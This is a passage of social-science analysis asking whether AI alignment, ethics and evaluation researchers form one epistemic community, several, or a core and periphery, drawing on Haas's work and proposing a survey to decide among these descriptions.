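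If there are several communities, each has to meet Haas's criteria on its own, and some do not. Evaluators are closer to a profession, and scholars of international security disagree about whether a faster AI race would be dangerous. Ethics researchers come closer to meeting the criteria, since many share a concern for justice and an account of how institutions cause harm, though their co-authorship network is scattered. Whether they form a separate community matters in practice because, according to Cross, any one community is likely to find it harder to succeed when others offer governments conflicting evidence.

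The distinction between a core and a periphery has a precedent in Haas's work on pollution in the Mediterranean. Several groups of natural scientists allied themselves with an epistemic community of ecologists. These scientists shared some of the community's causal beliefs and policy concerns, but not all of its values and theories, and Haas treated them as allies instead of members. Cryptographers who assess one AI result and virologists who write questions for a test fit this description well.

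The core depends on who chooses it. Putting alignment researchers at the centre makes ethics researchers look peripheral, but an ethics researcher could put fairness at the centre and Eliezer Yudkowsky near the edge. A periphery can also be so loose that no evidence counts against it, because an analyst can explain away any disagreement by moving the person who disagrees further out.

A survey could help decide among the three descriptions if it asked everyone the same questions and recorded who worked with whom. In a single community, agreement would stay high across all groups. With several communities, it would be high within each and drop sharply between them. With a core and a periphery, it would fall gradually with distance from the core. Field collected opinions, and Roytburg and Miller collected ties, but neither study has both for the same people.
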